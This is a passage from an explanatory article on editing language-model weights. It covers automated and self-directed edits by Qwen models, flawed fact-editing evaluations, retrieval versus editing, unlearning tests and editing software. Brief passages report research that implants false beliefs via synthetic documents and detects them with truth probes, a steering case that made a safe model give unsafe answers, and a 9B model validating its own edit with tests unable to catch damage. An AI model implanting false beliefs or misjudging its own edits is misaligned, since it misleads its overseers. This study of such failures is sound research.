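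Barry noticed that most of Astra's search amounted to solving a linear program by trial and error. In a linear program, the goal and the limits are all weighted sums, and standard software can find the best solution. Solving about two of these programs, at about a minute each, did the same job and changed an eighth as many weights. Barry reports that an ordinary steering vector also works.

Maier had complained that the post didn't compare the edit with any way of stopping loops that took less effort. Syed (2026) made one such comparison in *A Bias in Disguise*, training only the weights with the largest gradients (between 140 and 139,750 of them) on Qwen's own correct answers. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it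 to only 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered.

Most of the chosen weights take input from a few channels whose values hardly vary, so changing these weights has almost the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. Syed matched the accuracy of such an edit by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model.

Under the MIT test conditions, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction and the gradient edit scored about 45.6%. The gradient edit did better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,096, for example. Applying Astra's edit together with the gradient edit at half strength scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. That is higher than the unedited model's score with thinking off, so longer reasoning seems to help Qwen once it can finish.

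These comparisons greatly weaken the claim that Astra has a superhuman feel for a language model's weights. Astra did carry out a research project, from diagnosis to tested repair, with no person choosing the steps. Honnibal grants that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks.

### Sixteen more searches

Maier also complained that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each budget of forward passes, and that the results didn't improve steadily. With 25 passes, Qwen reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% it scored with 10 passes.

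In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Hu, Tang and colleagues, mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested how much the outcome varies by running 16 searches in which Astra edited either Qwen3.5-0.8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Each search had 50 forward passes, each with up to 512 answers. Astra saw only practice questions. At the end it chose which weights to submit, and it could keep the original ones.

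Three of the searches had the same model and the same goal, better scores on MATH-500. All three changed the same matrix, the output matrix of the last MLP layer, but in different ways:

| Search | Change | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One neuron's outgoing weights | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | Rank-one change to the whole matrix | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
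| Third | Rank-one change to the whole matrix | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

Luck clearly plays a large part, and changing more weights doesn't guarantee a larger gain. For most of its run, the second search also had different instructions, which focused on loops.

The first search produced the neatest edit. The last layer's output feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word. Astra averaged the directions that raise the scores of doubting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", and subtracted the average for words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted the result from the outgoing weights of neuron 507, so the more active that neuron is, the less likely the model is to write doubting words.

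Astra then ran controls on 48 practice questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The unedited model got 6 right and the edited one 20. Deleting the neuron gave 4, and reversing the direction at half strength gave 0. A random direction of the same length gave 10, so the direction mattered, though Astra tried only one random direction. On 1,152 fresh practice questions, the edit raised right answers from 126 to 484, fixing 377 answers and breaking 19. But on 64 problems from AIME, a harder competition, neither version got any right.

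The next table gives scores on the final test questions for the other searches and the first mathematics search. "Kept" means Astra submitted the original weights.

| Test | 0.8B before | 0.8B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35% | 37.80% | 97.70% | Kept |
| IFEval (instructions) | 21.40% | 58.12% | 89.30% | 91.14% |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.38% | 18.49% | 72.46% | 75.49% |
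| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 25.25% | 29.67% | 80.05% | Kept |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.54% | 3.08% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17% | Kept | 82.89% | Kept |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57% | Kept | 34.57% | Kept |

The larger model's gains are small, and its gain on SciCode is one extra problem out of 65. The 9B model had less room to improve on several tests, but plenty on MedXpertQA and SciCode. The smaller model's GPQA score is close to the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions.

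Gains on practice problems were a poor guide to gains on new questions. One edit to the 9B model raised its score on a batch of mathematics practice problems by 29.69 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. When an editor tries many changes on small batches, the best result is usually partly due to chance. In several of the six searches that kept the original weights, Astra had found a promising edit, but the gain shrank or vanished when it tested the edit on fresh questions.

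Several of these results fit the idea that the edits remove an obstacle, such as looping. A model that stops looping should improve on any test where loops had prevented correct answers, whatever the subject. The mathematics edit, applied unchanged, raised the 0.8B model's SciBench score to 21.48%, compared with 18.49% for the edit that Astra had made for SciBench. It also raised IFEval by 12.18 points and GPQA by 3.03, but left SciCode at zero. At 9B, the edit for IFEval cut unfinished answers from 58 to 2 in a practice set of 1,920 and reduced the total length of the answers by about 30%, while accuracy rose by less than two points.

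Getting a model to finish its answers doesn't help when it doesn't know the answer. In the MedXpertQA search on the 0.8B model, one edit reduced the number of unfinished answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but the number of right answers fell slightly, from 1,376 to 1,356.

### A model that edits itself

In the experiments so far, a much stronger model did the editing. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* whether a model can improve itself this way, which they call self-rewriting. They used four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

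A session starts with a report on how the model did on practice mathematics problems, including how many answers ran out of tokens. At each turn the model writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run Python code on its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its own activations on texts it chooses. It has 20 forward passes and 200 code runs. The software blocks gradients and optimisers but provides a function for the projection formula. The edit affects only the copy that the model is testing, so the model doing the reasoning stays the same.

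The main measuring tool is a paired test. The original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element in choosing each word. For each problem, let d be the edited model's share of right answers minus the original's. Over m problems,

gain = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − gain)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose the original and edited models each answer the same 100 problems once, and the edit fixes 8 answers and breaks 2. The gain is 6 points, with a standard error of 3.1. If the models had answered separate sets of 100 problems and each got about half right, the standard error would be about 7 points, and a gain of 6 would be very weak evidence that the edit helped. Pairing helps because a problem that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and subtracting their scores on each problem removes that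 shared difficulty.

In the 27B model's first successful session, the opening report showed that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the difference was large, but did worse in its paired tests. It then computed a direction at layer 8 from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from what the layer writes. In its own tests, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

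Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. The software tests each proposed edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decides whether to submit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on the 490 new problems, each answered eight times, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Fan and colleagues had set this final test in advance, and both gains are too large to be explained by luck across eight sessions.

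They also write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, which can wrongly suggest that the edits build on one another. Every session began from the original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one, and the edits submitted later happened to be better.

The 6.6-point gain came from an imprecise edit that raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and the setting affects how quickly that summary fades. As with the smaller Qwen, fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so at least part of this gain also came from letting the model finish more of its answers.

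### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit to an undamaged model fails, it is unclear whether the editor missed a solution or none existed. Fan and colleagues therefore set a second task with a known fault. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one MLP output matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread of values. The copy got every problem wrong. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupt.

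The 27B model found that activations in the copy grew sharply with depth and wrongly guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. After edits there failed, it compared the largest value with the median in each output matrix. The largest value was 1,397 times the median in layer 30's matrix, and no more than 162 times the median in any other. The model then capped values at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 other matrices in the first eleven layers.

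Accuracy on 200 new problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to layer 30, accuracy reached 55.0%. The diagnosis was therefore right, but the 19 other changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The repair also raised accuracy across six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the undamaged model's score, although the session never used images.

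This is a good demonstration of fault-finding, but the fault was very conspicuous. The largest corrupted value was about 140 times the largest original value in the same rows. A fault or habit that ordinary training produces wouldn't stand out this way. The model also reduced the noise enough for the rest of the network to work around it, but didn't recover the lost values.

### How the smaller models failed

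The smaller models failed at both tasks. Most of the 2B model's code didn't work, and it never ran itself or made an edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In its tests the edited version got every problem wrong, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model also tried noise, and tested its edits only on problems it was already getting wrong, so its tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Neither the 4B nor the 9B model got the damaged copy to solve any problems.

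Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The repair task supports this conclusion, since all four model sizes worked under the same conditions and only the largest succeeded. The evidence from healthy weights is weaker. The 27B model withdrew its edit when it had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer as the other models. It succeeded with a limit of 4,096, which made each test quicker and let it run more of them, but Fan and colleagues report no sessions with that limit for the smaller models. Each smaller model also had only one session per task, and the three mathematics searches in Shanghai show how much two sessions with the same model can differ.

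## Testing whether an edit worked

The 9-billion-weight model chose tests that couldn't detect the damage from its own edit. For years, the tests used in fact-editing research had a subtler version of this flaw. Researchers often reported reliability above 95%, largely because their tests gave the edited models help that no user could provide.

### Feeding the model the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so an early mistake tends to spoil the rest of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the test program prevents this by replacing each token the model writes with the correct one before the model generates the next. This is useful in training, but in a test it gives the model part of the correct answer.

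Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Left to itself, the edited model would say "Wilhelm Wien", who won in 1911. If each word is one token, the test goes like this:

1. The model writes "Wilhelm", which is correct.
2. It continues with "Wien", which is wrong.
3. The program replaces "Wien" with "Conrad". The model now reads "Wilhelm Conrad" and continues with "Röntgen", which is correct.

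The model scores two out of three for a wrong answer. The program also stops after three words because the correct answer has three, so any nonsense after that would not affect the score.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this help was worth. They tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, making each edit to a fresh copy. They scored every edit in the usual way and then under conditions closer to real use. In the second test, the prompt included instructions, the model wrote until it stopped by itself, and another language model judged the whole answer. They used two established test sets and a new one, QAEdit, which they built from ordinary question-answering data. These are the average reliability scores:

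| Test set | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Scores also fell sharply on the old test sets, so the new questions explain little of the drop. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME results use the corrected formula.

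| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt includes instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge replaces word matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

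For every method except GRACE, scores fell most when the model was allowed to finish its answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A model that keeps repeating the right name has learned the new fact, so the realistic scores partly measure a failure to stop. Failing to stop is still a serious fault in a product, but the edits probably changed more than 38.9% of the facts. GRACE failed because it applies an edit only when the activations closely match the saved ones, and adding instructions to the prompt was enough to prevent a match.

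After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, average reliability in the realistic test was about 9%. FT-M did best, with 53.1% on Llama 2 7B, but it left only 7.2% of the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

AlphaEdit scored 91.13% on reworded prompts after sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, but Yao, Chen and colleagues, who work on editing methods themselves, similarly call the edited model's real-world output unsatisfactory. For example, a model may name a company's new chief executive when asked directly, then go back to the old one when the fact comes up in a story.

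### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edited model can pass a test for the wrong reason, even when it writes its own answers. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English instead of French. They then gave the models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact shouldn't complete this with "English". They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the ordinary one.

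The test covered nine locate-then-edit methods on two models, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the target word after being edited with MEMIT. WikiCounterfact is a set of false facts built from Wikidata.

| Edit | Test prompt | Ideal score | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | High | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
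| "is English" | "is not" | Low | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | High | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not English" | "is" | Low | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

The result arises partly because the model computes the key for the new value at the end of the subject's name, before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the key is the same in both cases. The search for the value does take the later words into account, but it is designed only to make "English" more likely after one prompt, and no part of the formula trains the model when to avoid "English".

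Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output. They argue that seeking a given output with the smallest possible change encourages such shortcuts, which puts the whole approach in doubt. Their results support the weaker claim that high reliability doesn't show that a model has understood the new fact. The stronger claim, that the whole approach is in doubt, has some problems. On WikiCounterfact, the edited Llama model rarely gave the target word after "is not", which doesn't fit their statement that every method collapsed on every test set. The claim also depends on how often an unedited model makes this mistake with facts from its training, since few sentences break off after "is not". And their tests cover only locate-then-edit methods, so they provide little evidence about training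 on varied documents.

### New answers and old beliefs

An edited model may give the new answer but still classify it as false. Liu and colleagues tested this by turning each edit into a statement and asking the model whether it was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but classified only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%.

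These scores are too low to come from guessing, which would give about 50%. The simplest explanation is that the model still relies on the old fact when a question is asked in a different form, though 2,000 edits may also have damaged its ability to follow instructions. Edits with a method called EMMET didn't produce this gap. After them, the model produced only 38.2% of the new MQuAKE answers but called 74.1% of the statements true. A model that called every statement true would score 100%, so a better test would include false statements.

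Slocum and colleagues tested whether models keep implanted false facts when challenged. They asked models to criticise a text containing the false fact, and to debate a second model that argued against the fact. Models that had the fact only in their prompt used it readily in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, even after longer reasoning.

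The researchers also used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified the implanted falsehoods as true. The researchers then implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and trained a new probe on some of them. This probe correctly identified most of the remaining false facts but missed some plausible recent events. So even when a model behaves as if it believes a false fact, its activations can still differ from those for a true one. The probe may only detect that a fact fits badly with the model's other knowledge, but a shallow edit would also produce that poor fit.

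### How a local edit could spread

Side effects need separate tests, because an edit to one matrix can affect a model's performance on unrelated subjects. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a change that would be negligible where they vary a lot can swamp the normal signal where they barely vary.

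For each direction, let s be the typical size of the signal before the edit and c the change that the edit causes. The relative change is

R = |c| / s

Suppose the typical signal is 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts the activations by 0.1 along both. R, the shift divided by the typical signal, is then 0.01 for the first direction and 10 for the second. If 1,000 edits all push the same way, R grows to 10 and 10,000. Later layers would then receive inputs unlike any in training, which would add to the damage from the steady growth of the edited weights over long sequences of edits.

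Real models do have very weak directions. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction carries about 128 million times as much signal as the weakest. Ren and colleagues also found that R tended to be higher when ROME and MEMIT performed worse, though not with AlphaEdit. This is weak evidence of causation, because R and the damage could both rise with the number of edits.

A bigger doubt comes from layer 30 of Llama 2 13B, where the average R after a single edit was 266 for ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE alike. These methods change the weights in different ways, so something other than the edit may have produced most of that number. The theory also doesn't show that the weak directions matter to the model's answers. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that others can test.

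### Weight edits against a searchable list

The same paper's experiments are more convincing than its theory. Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple form of retrieval that several of them had introduced a year earlier. SCR keeps every new fact as text (He, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*). For each question, it looks for the most relevant fact and adds it to the prompt. If it finds nothing relevant, the model answers as usual.

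The models wrote their own answers, and a larger language model judged them. It agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table shows results for sequential ZsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
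| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

Locality here must mean accuracy on unrelated questions, since an unedited model would otherwise score 100%. The model therefore lost about half of its correct answers to those questions with AlphaEdit and none with SCR. SCR beat every weight-editing method in every condition tested, including on larger models with 13 and 14 billion weights. Most weight-editing methods failed on news events, even with a single event. That comparison favoured SCR somewhat, because SCR received the original text while the weight editors received a list of short facts extracted from it.

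Several methods also destroyed the reasoning model's ability to do mathematics. After ten edits, its average accuracy had fallen to zero with MEND, by 2.7 points with ROME and by 8.4 points with a related method, RECT. After 100 edits, it was close to zero with both ROME and RECT. The exception was AlphaEdit, which hardly changed accuracy after 100 edits and raised it slightly on some tests. The paper's claim that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is therefore too broad. But AlphaEdit didn't work at all on Llama 2 or Mistral in these experiments, and in others it caused severe damage after several thousand edits.

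Weight edits can also fail when the model reasons before answering. An edit could make the model predict the right next word, but during its reasoning the model often recalled the old fact and returned to it. Sometimes it made up an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

### When a weight edit could still be better

A weight edit adds no delay when the model answers a question, while retrieval requires a search and a longer prompt every time. Ren and colleagues found that none of the methods they timed was fast at both editing and answering. AlphaEdit took about six seconds per edit in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so 1,000 edits would take about 6,000 seconds. If we assume, for illustration, that retrieval adds 0.1 seconds to each question, those edits would start to save time after about 60,000 questions. Editing therefore suits a few stable facts in a heavily used model,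 provided that the edits pass the same tests as retrieval.

Retrieval may also be impossible. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make other people attach a search system, and a small device may have no room for one. Some changes, such as correcting a habit that persists despite instructions, are hard to put into a retrievable sentence, and adding text to a prompt can't delete anything from a model.

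### Suppressing an answer or removing the knowledge

Suppressing an answer makes the model less likely to give it, whereas removing the knowledge means that nobody can get it back by rewording the question, reading the activations or training the model a little more. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that a model gives someone's phone number from 0.9 to 0.001. Someone who asks 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of seeing the number at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even though an ordinary test would show a complete success.

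The true-or-false results suggest that replacing a fact with a new one doesn't delete it either, so a deletion test should include attempts to recover the old fact. One way is to train the edited model briefly on related text that doesn't contain the secret and see whether the secret returns. Another is to compare how fast the model relearns the deleted number with how fast it learns a made-up one. If it relearns the old number much faster, some trace of it probably remained. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments with planted facts, attacks recovered details that the models had stopped revealing.

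Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared editing with unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information. In their framework, both methods change a model's answers to some questions while protecting its answers to others. Editing aims for a specific new answer, and unlearning aims for a neutral one. They arranged facts in a hierarchy from broad topics to single details, then tested AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. These are the failure rates they observed on open-ended questions:

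| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads to related facts | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated tasks get worse | 18% | 10% |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
| The model makes up more facts | 5% | 4% |

Editing changed more than it should have, while unlearning didn't change enough. Unlearning failed most often at removing the target information, so it is a poor choice for private data unless recovery tests confirm that the data is gone. It was much faster than editing, taking about 0.2 hours for 1,000 examples compared with six hours.

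Luo and colleagues also had the unlearning method teach a replacement fact, so their experiments provide less evidence about true deletion than the term "unlearning" suggests. Many of their accuracy scores are also low. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, editing had the highest score at 25%, the score expected from guessing on questions with four options.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who plans to use an edited model:

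1. **Fix the tests before editing.** Write down the questions whose answers should change, the ones whose answers should stay the same, and the largest acceptable loss on each side-effect test. Score the unedited model on all of them.
2. **Let the model answer freely.** Give it the kind of prompt that users will write, let it stop by itself, and judge the whole answer.
3. **Change the form of the question.** Use rewordings, negations, other names for the subject, and a mixture of true and false statements to judge.
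4. **Test consequences and general ability.** Include questions that take several steps, along with mathematics, instruction-following and ordinary text.
5. **Try prompting and retrieval on the same questions.** An edit that does worse than a sentence in the prompt needs some other advantage.
6. **Repeat the search.** Run the whole editing process several times with different random seeds, and report every run.
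7. **Keep a final set of questions.** Use it once, after choosing the edit, with the paired test that Fan and colleagues used.

The last step guards against choosing an edit that scored well by luck. If someone tries 20 edits that do nothing, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points, the best will appear to gain about 5.6 points on average.

### An edit to reject

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to know 50 new product facts. Before editing, the staff decide that accuracy on reworded questions about these products must rise by at least 50 points, and that accuracy on other questions may fall by no more than 1 point. These are the invented results on the final set:

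| Questions | Unedited | Weight edit | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the new facts, reworded | 4.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| About anything else | 80.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |

The edit gains 67 points on its target, well above the minimum. But it fixes 12 answers and breaks 42 on 1,000 other questions, a net loss of 3.0 points with a standard error of 0.7. That loss is three times the limit and very unlikely to be due to chance.

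The edit would also reduce the total number of right answers in practice. If 100 of every 10,000 customer questions concern the new facts, the edit adds 67 right answers on those and loses 297 on the other 9,900, a net loss of 230. Retrieval adds 84 and loses about 20, a net gain of about 64. The staff should reject the edit and use retrieval. The edit would beat the unedited model only if more than about 4.3% of questions concerned the new facts, and retrieval would still do better.

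## Editing software that exists, and the problem of undo

Current software is much better at making edits than at undoing them. Restoring a model after a rejected edit is easy if someone kept a copy of the weights and has made no other edits since, but it can be hard otherwise. The tool that most resembles an image editor is still one for editing an image generator, while the tools for language models are mostly code libraries and dashboards for researchers.

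### Painting a second horse

Paint with Ember, which Goodfire launched in 2025, updates the idea behind GAN Paint. It runs on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion weights that can redraw a picture almost instantly. The tool changes activations in one fairly early layer, where the generator determines the overall composition. That layer represents the picture as a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and a sparse autoencoder describes each patch with about ten of its 10,240 features.

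That is too much detail for painting, so the program groups features that occur together in a picture into a few "concepts". In one picture, a language model labelled the concepts "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". To add a second horse, with invented numbers:

1. The user selects "galloping horse" and brushes over some empty patches of field.
2. The program sets the concept's strength in those patches to 4.
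3. The concept is a mix of features. If the mix is 0.75 of one feature and 0.25 of another, their strengths become 3 and 1.
4. The program turns these strengths back into activations and puts them into the layer.
5. The rest of the generator runs and draws a new picture.

Erasing sets the strength to zero, and dragging moves it to other patches. The user can also change the mix, for example making a boat look less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails. As with GAN Paint, none of this changes the weights.

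The user has to judge whether the feature labels are right. A language model wrote each label from three sample pictures, and Goodfire warns that the labels are often misleading for features that encode position, such as one that is active only in the corners. Brush strokes can also affect more than the painted patches. For example, painting the "fighting" feature between two animals makes them turn to face each other and bare their teeth.

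### Tools for editing facts

EasyEdit is a code library that puts many fact-editing methods behind one interface. The user supplies the prompt, the new answer, and a choice of method and settings. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) adds a graphical interface. It builds on an older tool, LM-Debugger, which displays activations down to single neurons and lets a user turn neurons up or down during a run. With *KnowledgeDebugger*, a user can measure an edit's effects across all layers, using built-in measures or new ones. The user still has to choose test questions that would reveal a bad edit.

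*EasyEdit2* (2025) does the same for steering. In one example, a few lines of code compute a direction from contrasting pairs of texts and shift a model's answers from English to Chinese. Its web demo lets users search for sparse autoencoder features and steer with them. In one case study, steering made a safe model give unsafe answers, so the software offers little protection against a bad choice of direction.

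### Editing a model as data

Penzai and Treescope, which Daniel Johnson of Google DeepMind released in 2024, are Python libraries that treat a model as a data structure. Treescope displays the model's structure as an outline that the user can expand down to coloured grids of individual weights, though it doesn't show what the weights mean. With Penzai, the user can, for example, select every attention layer and insert a step that changes each layer's output. This produces a modified copy and leaves the original unchanged.

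BrainSurgery, by Barmina and colleagues, changes saved checkpoints. The user writes a plan, a short text file that names an input, a list of changes and an output. One of their examples works like this:

1. The program opens the checkpoint.
2. It finds every matrix whose name matches a pattern for attention weights. In many transformers that means four matrices in each block, which produce the queries, the keys, the values and the layer's output.
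3. It multiplies every number in them by 0.5, so a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4.
4. It saves the result as a new file and leaves the input file as it was.

A plan can also contain checks, for instance that a matrix has 2 rows and 2,048 columns, or that it equals the matching one in a reference file. If a check fails, the run stops. A web interface lets the user try changes one at a time and compare the weights before and after. The program can then save the steps it carried out as a new plan, so that someone else can repeat them. In one comparison, a 100-line plan did the same job as 421 lines of ordinary code.

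These checks confirm that the program followed the plan, but not that the plan was a good idea. For example, halving the four matrices reduces the effect of attention by more than half, because the changes multiply. A query and key that scored 8 before the edit now score 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, so the model spreads its attention more evenly. Halving the value and output matrices also cuts what the layer adds to the residual stream to roughly a quarter. The user would have to run the model to find out how this changes its answers.

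### A platform for sale

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a 2026 commercial platform for training and debugging models. An AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. It can look for predictions that rest on accidental patterns in the data or signs of too little training. Companies have to request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the business price at $1,000 per user per month, while research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost over a million dollars.

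Goodfire's page gives no measured results. Much of what the company offers is help changing the training data, the training goal or the model's design, rather than editing finished weights. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it is also working on ways to identify in advance which concepts a training update is likely to affect.

### The tools side by side

"Not described" means that Goodfire's pages about the product don't mention the function.

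| Function | Paint with Ember | KnowledgeDebugger and EasyEdit | Penzai and Treescope | BrainSurgery | Silico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable view | The picture and its labelled concepts | Activations and scores by layer | An outline of the model's parts | Names, shapes and values of matrices | Features and diagnostic reports |
| Selection | A concept and some patches | A fact, a method and its settings | Parts, by type or position | Matrices by name, or a slice of one | Features linked to a fault |
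| Local change | Concept strength in those patches | A weight edit, or neurons turned up or down | A replaced or added part | Arithmetic on the selected weights | Mostly changes to training |
| Preview | A new picture almost at once | Scores after the edit | Whatever tests the user runs | Old and new weights compared | Results of experiments |
| Layers | One per concept | Only with methods such as GRACE | Added parts that the user can remove | None | Not described |
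| History | Not described | Logs of each run | The user's own code | A log that can run again as a plan | Not described |
| Undo | Not described | A saved model state | The unchanged original | The input file, or a plan that reverses the change | Not described |

Users can restore an earlier version of the model from a saved copy, but none of these tools seems to have an option to remove one early weight edit and keep the later ones.

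### Why undo is harder than it sounds

Restoring a checkpoint brings back the old weights exactly, but it also removes every edit made since. If the third of 500 edits turns out to be wrong, restoring the checkpoint saved just before that edit also removes the 497 edits that followed.

The alternative is to store the change each edit makes to the weights and subtract it later. A rank-one edit takes little storage. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's change to a matrix of about ten million weights can be stored as one column of 1,600 numbers and one row of 6,400. Subtracting an earlier edit is a problem, though, if others followed it, because the program computed the later edits from weights that already included it.

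Let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix again. Edit A makes the key (1, 0) return (1, 2). It adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the weights now have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1).

Edit B should make the key (1, 1) return (1, 5). The weights already return (1, 3), so B only has to add (0, 2) to the output. If B must also leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged, as AlphaEdit would require for a preserved key, it adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2) to the weights. The weights now have rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and both edits work.

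Subtracting A's change leaves rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) returns (1, 0) again, as it should. But (1, 1) now returns (1, 3) instead of (1, 5), because A's change had been supplying part of B's answer. Without A, the gap for B would have been (0, 4).

Suppose B was meant for the key (0, 1), with the target (0, 3). Edit A doesn't affect that key, so the gap is (0, 2) with or without A, and B adds the same matrix as before. Subtracting A works in this case, because (0, 1) still returns (0, 3). The weights are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone whether A is safe to remove.

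Keys in real models usually overlap at least slightly, so most such removals are approximate. The dependable method is to restore the checkpoint from before the bad edit and redo all the later edits, which requires a record of every request and setting. Redoing 497 edits at AlphaEdit's six seconds each would take about 50 minutes, and the resulting model would need testing again.

Rounding is a smaller problem. In a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, because that is the closest number to 1.0003 that the format can represent. Subtracting 0.0003 afterwards gives about 0.9995 instead of the original 1. Arithmetic can't reverse some changes, such as setting a matrix to zero, but it may work well for others. Barmina and colleagues applied a series of changes with BrainSurgery, reversed them, and found that the restored model chose the same next token as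 the original on all 50 test prompts.

### Undoing an edit with another edit

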